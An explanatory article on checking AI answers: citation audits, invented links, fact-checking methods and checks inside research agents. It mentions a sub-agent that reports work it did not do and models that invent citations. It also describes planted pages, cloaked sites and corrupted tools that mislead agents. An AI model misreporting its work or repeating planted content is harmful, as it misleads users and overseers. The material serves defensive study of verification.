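1. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model breaks each sentence into single statements and replaces words like "it" with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
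2. **Get the evidence.** To test support, the program fetches the cited page. To test truth, it searches for new evidence.
3. **Judge each claim.** A model compares the claim with the text and chooses a label, such as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. **Combine the results.** Most studies report the share of claims with support. A program that helps readers might instead list the claims that failed, since twelve supported claims about a drug's history don't make up for an unsupported dose.

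Errors can enter at every step. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had two people check how well a model split 100 AI Overviews into claims. Only 24 of the model's 1,379 claims were faulty, but it left out 273 facts, about one in six, so the later steps couldn't test them.

The way a model splits a sentence into claims also affects the score. One claim in the same audit described Artemis II as "a crewed mission that orbits the Moon". According to the cited source, the mission loops around the Moon without entering orbit, so the checker marked the whole claim as incorrect. The mission did have a crew, so if the model had split the sentence into two claims, one of them would have been correct.

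### Citation precision and recall

*Citation recall* is the share of claims needing support that have it from their own citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim beside them:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{claims that need support}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

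Suppose an assistant makes four claims about a museum and cites pages A, B and C.

| Claim | Citations | Content of the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931 | A, B | Both give 1931 |
| It holds 40,000 objects | A, C | C gives this figure, A gives none |
| Entry is free every Sunday | C | Entry is free on the first Sunday of the month |
| The museum closes on Mondays | None | |

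Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their claim, so precision is 60%. Deleting the citation for free entry would raise precision to 75%, although the claim would still be wrong. Adding more citations to every claim might raise recall but would probably lower precision, so it makes sense to report both. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true, and the museum may well close on Mondays whatever the citations show.

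Early AI search engines did poorly on recall. According to Luo and colleagues, Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in the engines' answers. Two years later, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

### Links and references that never existed

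Checking whether a page exists is the easiest of the four tests to automate. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, most released in 2025 or earlier. When a link did not open, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted the link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not.

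Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links (13.3%) and gave about 113 links per question. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5% of its links, and most of its broken links led to pages that had once existed.

The researchers describe their estimates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they left out links to pages that blocked automated requests. But the archive has never saved some real pages, which pushes the estimates up, so the true rate could be higher or lower than they estimate.

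Giving models a tool to check their own links removed most of the broken ones. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept producing links that had already failed the check, and 7.5% of its final links were broken. The tool tests only whether a page exists, so a model could replace an invented link with a real page that doesn't support the claim.

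Invented academic references can be much more common, and courts have punished lawyers when they appeared in legal filings. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates of invented references from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 among ten models. The two GPT-5 models also gave far fewer references than the others in response to the same prompts, so their rates may be lower partly because they leave out references that other models would invent.

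### One unsupported claim in nine

Xu and colleagues audited Google's AI Overviews by running 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers could check 7,491 of these overviews, which contained 98,020 claims. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare each claim with the text of every page cited in the same overview.

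| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or nearly one claim in nine. Readers can't detect these failures from the overview alone, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

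The unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. Every claim was supported in 42% of overviews, compared with about 22% ($0.89^{13}$) if the unsupported claims had been spread at random among overviews of 13 claims each.

The 11.0% rate could be too high, because the researchers did not fetch social media and video pages. If those pages supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the checker fetched them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather pages had newer forecasts by then.

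The figure could also be too low. Two people reviewed 20 of the checker's verdicts for each label and found one "clear" verdict and one "vague" verdict that overstated the support. If 5% of the "clear" claims actually had no support, the overall rate would rise by about four percentage points, but a sample of 20 is too small to show whether that is the case.

### A medical audit with a much lower score

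Agnoli and colleagues found far less support when they sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with grading criteria written by physicians. Google returned 3,474 usable overviews containing 24,060 statements, and the researchers could score 12,175 of them.

| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by its citation, according to the checker | 5,735 | 23.8% |
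| Not supported by its citation, according to the checker | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual but without a citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Undecided because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The checker, a small model called HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the scorable statements. To estimate its errors, the researchers judged 100 statements themselves. HallOumi recognized 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported, and wrongly accepted 9.1% of those that people considered unsupported. If $p$ is the true share with support, the checker should therefore accept

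$$0.761\,p+0.091\,(1-p)=0.471.$$

Solving for $p$ gives 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%, mostly because the correction relies on only 100 statements.

This estimate leaves out factual statements without citations. Counting those as unsupported, as citation recall does, would lower the figure to about 40%. Google also cited nothing in 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

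Xu and colleagues' figure of 89% is much higher. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the other audit used simpler questions, but that probably explains only part of the gap, because Agnoli and colleagues' support rate was only 49.9% even for short questions, before any correction. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their health category, though from only 74 overviews.

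The rules for counting support probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from pages cited for that particular statement. HallOumi also checked each page in short sections and required one section to support a whole sentence, so it could reject a sentence that combined facts from two pages. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that HallOumi's developer, Oumi, found 67% support in its own test of AI Overviews. Clicking the link beside a sentence is closer to the medical audit's test.

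### Support, credibility and truth

Both audits also examined the quality of the cited sources. Xu and colleagues used website credibility scores from 0 to 1. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the full first page of search results. Agnoli and colleagues instead scored individual pages on features such as named authors and disclosed funding. Pages cited in AI Overviews scored slightly worse than the top five search results on four of six criteria.

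These results conflict less than they seem to. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the top five search results, the advantage disappeared in their data too. AI Overviews seem to cite better sources than the average first-page link, but not better than the links people are most likely to read. Xu and colleagues also found that citing good sources did little to ensure that a claim was supported.

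Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the medical answers themselves against the physicians' criteria. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statement to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained one.

Overviews with more supported statements scored no better for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), and those without citations did about as well as the rest. This may be because Google's model writes some answers from what it learned in training and finds citations afterward.

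But this doesn't show that support is useless as a sign of truth. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and a citation can't support something the answer leaves out. HallOumi's mistakes would also make any real relationship between support and truth look weaker. A better test would compare individual statements to see whether supported ones are more likely to be true than unsupported ones.

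### Sources in news answers

News organizations have measured a broader range of sourcing errors, including claims credited to the wrong outlet. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

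According to the EBU (2025), 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) and 20% had major accuracy problems. Overall, 45% had at least one significant issue, which the EBU and BBC define as one that could materially mislead the user.

Gemini raised the average considerably. Its sourcing failure rate was 72%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC, while every other assistant's was below 25%. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

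The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study in February 2025, when 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives the later figure as 37%. Although the assistants have changed a good deal since October 2025, the EBU was still using that month's results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The judges knew the material well enough to notice misattributions, but they had an interest in the result because they worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences.

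### When searching makes a checker worse

A program that checks whether a claim is true has to search beyond the cited pages, but a poor search can make its results worse than no search. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 718 scientific claims from five expert-maintained databases. The models could mark each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

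The clearest example comes from 305 claims about which signaling molecules act on which receptors in the body. In the simple search, the model read the summaries of the first five papers found. The other two methods, ReAct and ProClaim (the researchers' own system), could search repeatedly, and both used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 53% | 22% | 25% |
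| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple search | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple search | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| ReAct | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| ProClaim | 78% | 17% | 5% |

The simple search roughly doubled the share of wrong answers because the models gave verdicts more often. When the summaries didn't mention a claim, the models often marked it as refuted.

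Simple search lowered Gemini's accuracy on three of the five sets of claims, but Claude's on only one. Claude's largest gains are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had removed claims from three of the sets if a model could answer them correctly without searching. That made searching look more useful than it would be for ordinary claims.

ProClaim extracts relevant facts from each paper, records whether they support or oppose the claim, and uses that record to plan its next search. To test how useful the record is, Ai and colleagues gave Claude the same retrieved papers in different forms for 200 of the claims. Claude agreed with the experts 77% of the time when it read the extracted facts, 70% with the full text and 65% with the summaries. These papers were ordinary research, so the experiment didn't test how well ProClaim handles planted ones.

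### When a false page supports a false claim

An answer that gives the scammer's number for Instamart and cites the forum comments has citation precision and recall of 100%. Training a model to follow its sources more closely would reduce invented claims but also make it repeat planted ones more faithfully.

Credibility scores can help with unknown websites, but they usually rate a whole site or section. The scores that Xu and colleagues used can't distinguish an honest forum comment from one that a deceiver has edited. They also covered only 60% of the pages that AI Overviews cited.

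The problem is harder to notice in long reports, where a false conclusion may sit among dozens of accurate citations. Luo and colleagues also found that planted pages can change a report's recommendation by introducing a made-up standard for comparing products. A reader who checks each claim separately could find support for every sentence and still miss that the comparison was misleading.

To catch this, a checker could ask whether any established testing body uses the standard.

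### When agents and people see different pages

Opening a citation doesn't always show what the agent read, because a deceptive site can show people a different page. Many honest sites also treat automated visitors differently, usually by blocking them. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to test links to sites that had refused automated requests, 99.7% of the links worked.

An automated checker might see the same false page as the agent and mark the claim as supported, while a person who sees the harmless version might conclude that the model invented the claim.

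The most useful record is a copy of the page, which the agent saves as it reads. A person can then check whether the model misread the page or repeated it accurately. The short quotations in Claude's citations serve the same purpose on a small scale. A full copy is better because it also preserves the context, but a reader still has to trust whoever stores it.

A copy in a public archive is weaker evidence of what the agent saw. The archive may have saved the page on a different day. The archive's software is also an automated visitor, so the site could have shown it either version. Agnoli and colleagues used archived copies when other ways of fetching a page failed, so their checker may sometimes have read a different version from the one Google used.

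If no saved copy of the page exists, fetching it again can help. The checker opens the address in an ordinary browser on a different network and compares the text with what an automated request returns. The two may differ for innocent reasons, such as an update or a regional version of the page. To rule these out, the checker can make both requests from the same country at about the same time, and repeat them. If the claim appears every time for the automated request and never in the browser, the site is probably set up to show automated visitors different text.

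Matching pages are weaker evidence that the site is honest, because it may recognize both requests as checks or may have stopped showing the false version after the agent's visit. If the pages consistently differ, the safest response is to set aside that source and any others with the same owner, then look for the claim elsewhere.

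## How can a person check an answer, and do people do it?

Most people who doubt an AI answer have a browser and a few minutes to spare, but no record of what the agent read. They can still check it in five steps:

1. Pick the claim that matters. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and perhaps only one or two affect what the reader will do next.
2. Find out who is behind the page that the claim comes from.
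3. Leave the page and see what others have written about the claim.
4. Trace the claim back to its origin, such as a study, a speech or an official document.
5. Look for evidence against the claim. Someone who searches only for support may find planted pages and miss the correction.

Most of this advice is older than AI assistants. It comes from research on professional fact-checkers and from efforts to teach students the same habits.

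### How fact-checkers read

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The fact-checkers read *laterally*, glancing at a site and then opening new tabs to see what others said about it. The historians and students tended to stay on the site and were often misled by features such as an official-looking logo or domain name.

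In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its website, however, looks like a neutral medical body's. The researchers gave two points for a specific and correct description of each site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong conclusion.

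| Group | Average score, College | Average score, Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The average and spread of the students' scores on the College's site imply that 21 of the 25 scored zero. Most students thought the College was the more reliable of the two. The differences between groups were very large. Based on the researchers' test statistic, they accounted for about 63% of the variation in ranked scores on the College's site.

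One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the College's name and opened its Wikipedia entry, which described the split and linked to reports from newspapers and advocacy groups. Within a minute and a half, he had learned who published the bullying article and returned to it.

The study shows what professional fact-checkers do, but it doesn't show whether other people can learn to do it. The two organizations are also unusually easy to confuse, so the groups might differ less on ordinary websites. Lateral reading works only if somebody reliable has written about the source, and in a data void often nobody has.

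### SIFT and its revision for AI

The digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, describes a version of this approach for students:

- **Stop** and ask whether the website and its reputation are familiar. Stop again if the search starts to wander.
- **Investigate the source.** A minute is usually enough to learn that, say, the dairy industry made a video about the benefits of milk.
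- **Find better coverage.** If an unfamiliar koala charity announces that koalas are extinct, looking for trusted reporting on koalas may be quicker than researching the charity.
- **Trace** claims, quotes and pictures to their original context, in case somebody cut something out or added a misleading caption.

The project page *SIFT* says that hundreds of North American research libraries teach SIFT, but the results depend on how people learn it. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, Caulfield writes that the best courses he has seen took about seven hours and included a lot of practice. He has seen good but weaker effects from two 45-minute sessions, and expects no effect from showing people a graphic for a couple of minutes. These are his impressions of other people's studies rather than a measured comparison.

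Some results have been discouraging. In a 2025 study by Pimentel, Richey and colleagues, listed on the project page, teachers trained seventh and eighth graders to evaluate science information online. The pupils improved very little or got worse, because they became more skeptical of all news, not just false news. A 2024 study in *Nature*, also cited on the page, found that searching for more information can increase belief in a false story when poor sources dominate the results. Researchers don't know how long the benefits of training last, or whether students use the method outside class.

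In March 2026, Caulfield published a draft of SIFT for the AI era, partly because people now often see claims without any sign of where they came from. His team had studied three days of Twitter posts about the October 7, 2023, attack on Israel. Seven popular accounts that existed only on Twitter, most of which shared unsourced information, got 1.6 billion views, while the six most-followed news organizations got 112 million.

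The draft therefore starts with the claim instead of the person who shared it, whom Caulfield compares to a mail carrier. The user gives the claim to an AI system, asks about the evidence, requests better sources, then opens them to check whether the AI described them accurately. Caulfield summarizes this last step as "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM" (large language model). He had not tested the draft in classrooms when he published it.

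Like a mail carrier, an AI assistant delivers a claim that somebody else published, so the source to investigate is the page behind the answer.

### Checking a claim about Ukrainian soldiers

For example, one of Meta AI's answers in NPR's audit included the claims that France had treated Ukrainian soldiers in 2025, that thousands of them had stayed illegally, and that *Le Point* had reported this. The claim about *Le Point* is the best one to check first, because it is easy to check and the rest of the answer depends on it.

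Investigating the source can mislead here. A reader who looks up *Le Point* will find an established news magazine, but anyone can put a respected name on a video or web page. The reader still has to check whether the magazine published the story.

The next step is to look for the story elsewhere, in French as well as English, because thousands of foreign soldiers living in France illegally would be major news there. Suppose a true story of this kind would have a 90% chance of appearing in other reputable French outlets, and a false one almost none. If a search that would have found such coverage finds none, the odds that the claim is true fall by a factor of about ten.

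To trace the claim, the reader can search the magazine's own website for the article, then follow the pages that repeat the story back to the earliest version. In this case, they lead back to the video impersonating *Le Point*, which pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread, according to NPR. Evidence against the claim could include a denial by the magazine, a fact-check or official figures.

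The only evidence Meta AI offered was a fake video, which is reason enough not to repeat the claim. The fake doesn't prove that no Ukrainian patient overstayed, and checking that would require French immigration records.

An AI assistant can save time at most of these steps and provide leads for the reader to follow up. It can translate the search terms into French, suggest which government department would have the figures, and find pages in languages the reader doesn't know. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found debunkings of some false stories that existed only in Turkish. In another of NPR's tests, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

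But the assistant's statements about its sources aren't evidence. Meta AI was wrong about *Le Point*, and its caution about official confirmation described only its own search, which could have missed something. To check either statement, the reader would have to find the original article or repeat the search.

An assistant's links may also lead to a secondary source rather than the original. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes an exercise on a story that chocolate improves memory. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine, linked to a news page, which linked to the study. The study's highlights mentioned flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate.

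### Asking the chatbot to look again

Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question. He told NPR that asking it to look at the evidence and sources and summarize them usually produces a better response than the first.

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield bases the advice on more than a thousand tests, which he scored with a grading program he built. Almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answers on average, even "What should a person know about this issue?", but questions about evidence worked best.

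In one example, Caulfield gave AI Mode a social media post accusing the bowling company Bowlero of harming league play. The first answer mostly restated the accusation. He then asked for the evidence for and against it, and the new answer included both. According to this answer, league fees had risen in many places after Bowlero took over, but one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, compared with about $50,000 from a league over 36 weeks. Many of the citations were to Reddit, and Caulfield writes that he would trace the $60,000 figure before relying on it.

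When he also tried asking about the evidence first, without giving AI Mode the post, the answer was more like a guide for someone deciding whether to go bowling that evening. The first exchange therefore gives the model context for the question, even if the user doesn't read the answer.

A follow-up gives the model more time and context, and asking for both sides may lead to searches that the original claim would not have prompted. New material probably matters a great deal, since in Wang and colleagues' medical experiment an instruction to play devil's advocate had no effect without documents.

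The evidence for the technique is still informal. Caulfield says some answers were dramatically better but doesn't quantify the average improvement. He ran the tests while working with Google on teaching materials for AI Mode. He also says he tested the technique on specific claims, so the results may not apply to open-ended questions.

A second answer from a model doesn't count as a second source, because if planted pages led to the first answer, they are still in the conversation and the model may summarize them again. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Caulfield on a case in which a model's first answers were wrong because it had accurately summarized web pages that contained misinformation. Caulfield's solution was to make the model look further, for example by asking it for the most recent information.

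Comparing the links in two answers shows whether the second adds new evidence. It adds none if both cite the same pages, however careful it sounds. A new, independent page adds evidence if the reader opens it and finds that it addresses the claim. If the answers contradict each other, the cited pages are the best place to find out which one is wrong.

### How often people check

Reeves's figure that one in four ChatGPT users click through to links relies on self-reports, and users who open a page don't necessarily compare it with the answer.

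In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data analysis or design to make and interpret charts with ChatGPT, using data about movies or cars. Across 60 sessions, only three participants tried to verify the data, once each. Eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT's output, but only two of them tried to verify it.

Those three mainly asked ChatGPT for its equations or methods. This can reveal a bad method, but it still relies on ChatGPT's account of its own work.

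In 26 of the sessions, ChatGPT produced a chart that was unusable or hard to use, or the participant wrote down a false conclusion. Other problems were harder to see. For example, two participants got nearly identical charts of movie budgets and earnings over time, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the movies' figures in one chart and added them up in the other. Participants still rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 on average.

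These results may not apply to cited answers about news or health. The participants were 18 to 30 years old, and a bad chart would have had no consequences for them. The researchers also identified attempts to verify data from what people typed to ChatGPT, so they could have missed someone who compared a chart with the spreadsheet without mentioning it.

People who check more seem to judge answers better. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire over six studies with 1,341 people. In the final study, people with higher scores checked more often, used a wider range of methods and were better at judging whether a chatbot's statements were true. However, they may have known more or tried harder, so the study doesn't show that persuading other people to check would make them equally accurate.

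### Articles, extracts and explanations

Showing evidence beside an answer might make checking easier. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with 162 members of the US public. Each participant judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

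| | Full article | Three extracts | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Confidence in own judgments (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
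| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The calculated rows follow from the published averages. If people accept a share $c$ of correct answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{answers accepted}=0.7c+0.3w,\qquad \text{judgments right}=0.7c+0.3(1-w).$$

For the explanation group, subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.808-0.865=0.3(1-2w)$, so $w$ is about 0.6.

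Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who saw explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. They were just as confident in their judgments, and they had more trust in the AI that wrote the answers.

This problem would be even harder to see if errors were rarer. If 5% of answers were wrong and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those with explanations would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for those with the article and 84% for those with extracts. Explanations would look like the best aid even though people who used them still accepted most of the wrong answers.

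The researchers probably made the effect larger by asking a small model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. They also told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer. A stronger model told to look for mistakes might do less harm. The type of help made no clear difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as where a study took place. The differences appeared in lists and summaries.

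People who saw extracts caught the most errors but also rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for people with the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the extracts didn't contain enough information to confirm it. A product could reduce this problem by linking each extract to the full document.

The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 17 minutes on the task, and professionals might be more careful. Participants checked only whether an answer matched its article. None of the three aids would have helped them notice that the article was false.

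### Warnings and AI advisers

Organizations increasingly offer their own AI advisers, such as customer-service chatbots and medical assistants, usually with a warning that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the evidence on how people use such systems and found few studies of them in real settings. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as quizzes and simulated advice.

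The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its main table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

A system's accuracy when tested alone can also be a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it. In a trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios, Bean and colleagues found that language models working alone identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used their usual resources. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but the gap came from how people and models worked together as well as from the models' errors.

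General warnings have had weak and mixed effects. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI in advance made people trust it less in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false statements.

Citing sources seems to help readers more than explaining an answer does. In a large experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete. But if the source is a planted page, a reader who opens it will find that it agrees with the answer.

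A warning strong enough to change people's behavior could also make them reject true answers. If 95 out of 100 answers are true and a general warning makes people reject an extra 10% of answers at random, the extra rejections would include 19 true answers for every false one. No study in the review establishes how often this happens, but the pupils who became skeptical of all news show that training can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging overreliance. All three reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

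More specific information may avoid this trade-off. Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of tasks. A search assistant could apply this by warning users to check customer-service phone numbers on the company's own website or app.

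## Where can checks be placed inside an AI agent?

A reader of a finished report can check only what it contains, but the people who build or run the agent can also check each of its components, such as its planner, search tool or memory. A check is most useful when it compares a component's output with evidence that neither the component nor a deceiver could have changed.

### One task, seven components

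Suppose a clinic asks a research agent which portable power station would keep its vaccine refrigerator running through an eight-hour power cut. Each component of the agent relies on something that could be wrong.

| Component | What it relies on | How it can go wrong | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The question and the pages read so far | A page introduces a misleading standard of comparison | Compare the plan with a list of needs that the clinic wrote before the search |
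| Search tool | The search service's index and ranking | Someone inserts entries, or the service misses the best page | Repeat the search through an unrelated service |
| Page reader | The text that the website returned | The page is false | Compare key figures with the manufacturer's manual |
| Other tools, such as a calculator or price database | Correct inputs and working software | A faulty or altered tool returns a wrong number | Recalculate from the raw data |
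| Memory | Notes from earlier steps | A note contains an error or no longer shows its source | Compare the note with a saved copy of the page |
| Sub-agents | Their instructions and the pages they find | One reports work it didn't do | Compare its account with the record of its tool use |
| Report writer | The notes and the sub-agents' findings | It leaves out a doubt or adds a claim | Compare the report with the notes, pages and records |

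Suppose the refrigerator draws 60 watts on average, and one power station stores 500 watt-hours, of which 85% is usable. The station would run the refrigerator for about 7.1 hours, which is too short. But a planted page gives the capacity as 700 watt-hours, and a sub-agent copies that figure into the agent's notes. The calculator then returns 9.9 hours, and the report recommends the product with a link to the page. The arithmetic is right and the citation supports the claim, so someone who checks only the report may find nothing wrong. Comparing the sub-agent's figure with the manual before the calculation would expose the error.

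Missing evidence is harder to notice than false evidence. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes blind spots in search tools that match documents by meaning. These tools never return some relevant documents, and the language model gets no signal that anything is missing, so it relies on what it learned in training. An operator can test for this by searching for documents they know are in the collection.

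A second search service also helps against false entries inserted into search results. According to Luo and colleagues, agents that follow up on what they read often dilute the effect of a single false entry, but this protects them much less when someone can add an entry to the results of every search.

An agent's memory needs a record of where each note came from. The document-writing system in *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) stores each document's source, the task it belonged to and the verdicts of the system's checkers. If the clinic's agent kept such a record and someone later discovered that the 700 figure was false, they could find every note that relied on it. Waites hasn't measured whether the stored records improve later work. Stored verdicts can also go out of date, so it seems safer to recheck prices and phone numbers each time.

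### What a check at every step is worth

If an agent takes five steps that are each right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, all five are right in $0.95^5$, or 77%, of runs. A check that finds and corrects 80% of the errors at each step reduces the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, so all five are right in $0.99^5$, or 95%, of runs.

A single check on the final report would do just as well if it caught and corrected 80% of bad reports, since $0.774+0.8\times0.226$ is also about 95%. But many early errors leave no trace in the report, as with the power station. If the final check caught and corrected only 30% of bad reports, about 84% of all reports would be right.

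These figures depend on several assumptions. If errors tend to cluster in the same runs, more than 77% of unchecked runs would be error-free, possibly as many as 95%. Checks also raise false alarms. If each of the five checks wrongly stops 5% of good steps, 23% of flawless runs will be interrupted at least once. A verifier may also catch far fewer than 80% of a component's errors if it uses the same model and reads the same page.

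The most important assumption is that nobody chooses where the errors occur. Suppose an operator checks four of the five steps. If all errors are accidental, 91% of runs are right ($0.99^4\times0.95$). But if a deceiver targets the unchecked step and succeeds half the time, only 48% of the targeted runs are right. An operator who can run only one or two checks should therefore consider which steps outsiders can reach most easily, as well as which steps go wrong most often.

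### When an agent's tools contradict each other

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested what happens when the tools are wrong. Language models had to classify records of network traffic as harmless or as one of five types of attack, or abstain. They couldn't see the raw records, only the verdicts of four detection programs, each with a stated confidence. On clean data, three of the programs were right more than 99% of the time, and the fourth was right 81% of the time.

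Zhang replaced the verdicts of up to three detectors with the same wrong answer, at confidence levels typical of their correct answers. Depending on the version, the corrupted detectors stayed the same for a whole block of records or changed from record to record.

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, has four steps:

1. Count the detectors' votes equally and ignore their stated confidence.
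2. Compare the raw record with labelled examples of earlier traffic to see which type it most resembles. The detectors can't influence this comparison.
3. If no more than one detector dissents and the raw data support the majority, accept the verdict.
4. Otherwise, have a fixed rule or a language model use the raw-data comparison to test the leading candidates. Either can abstain.

The table shows the percentage of records that each method classified correctly, with abstentions counted as errors. The ranges cover the two versions of the test.

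| Method | No detectors corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 71–72 | 28–31 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no verification | 100 | 64–72 | 29–34 | 7–8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no verification | 97 | 50–54 | 16–21 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with verification | 100 | 100 | 91–92 | 87–88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with verification | 100 | 100 | 89–90 | 84 |
| Fixed rule, with verification | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80–83 |
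| Raw-data comparison alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Verification helped greatly, but much of the improvement came from the raw-data comparison (last row), which was perfect on its own because Zhang had not yet tampered with it. The fixed rule did at least as well as the language models unless three detectors were corrupted. So these results mainly show the value of an excellent independent check, and we can learn less from them about how well language models weigh conflicting evidence.

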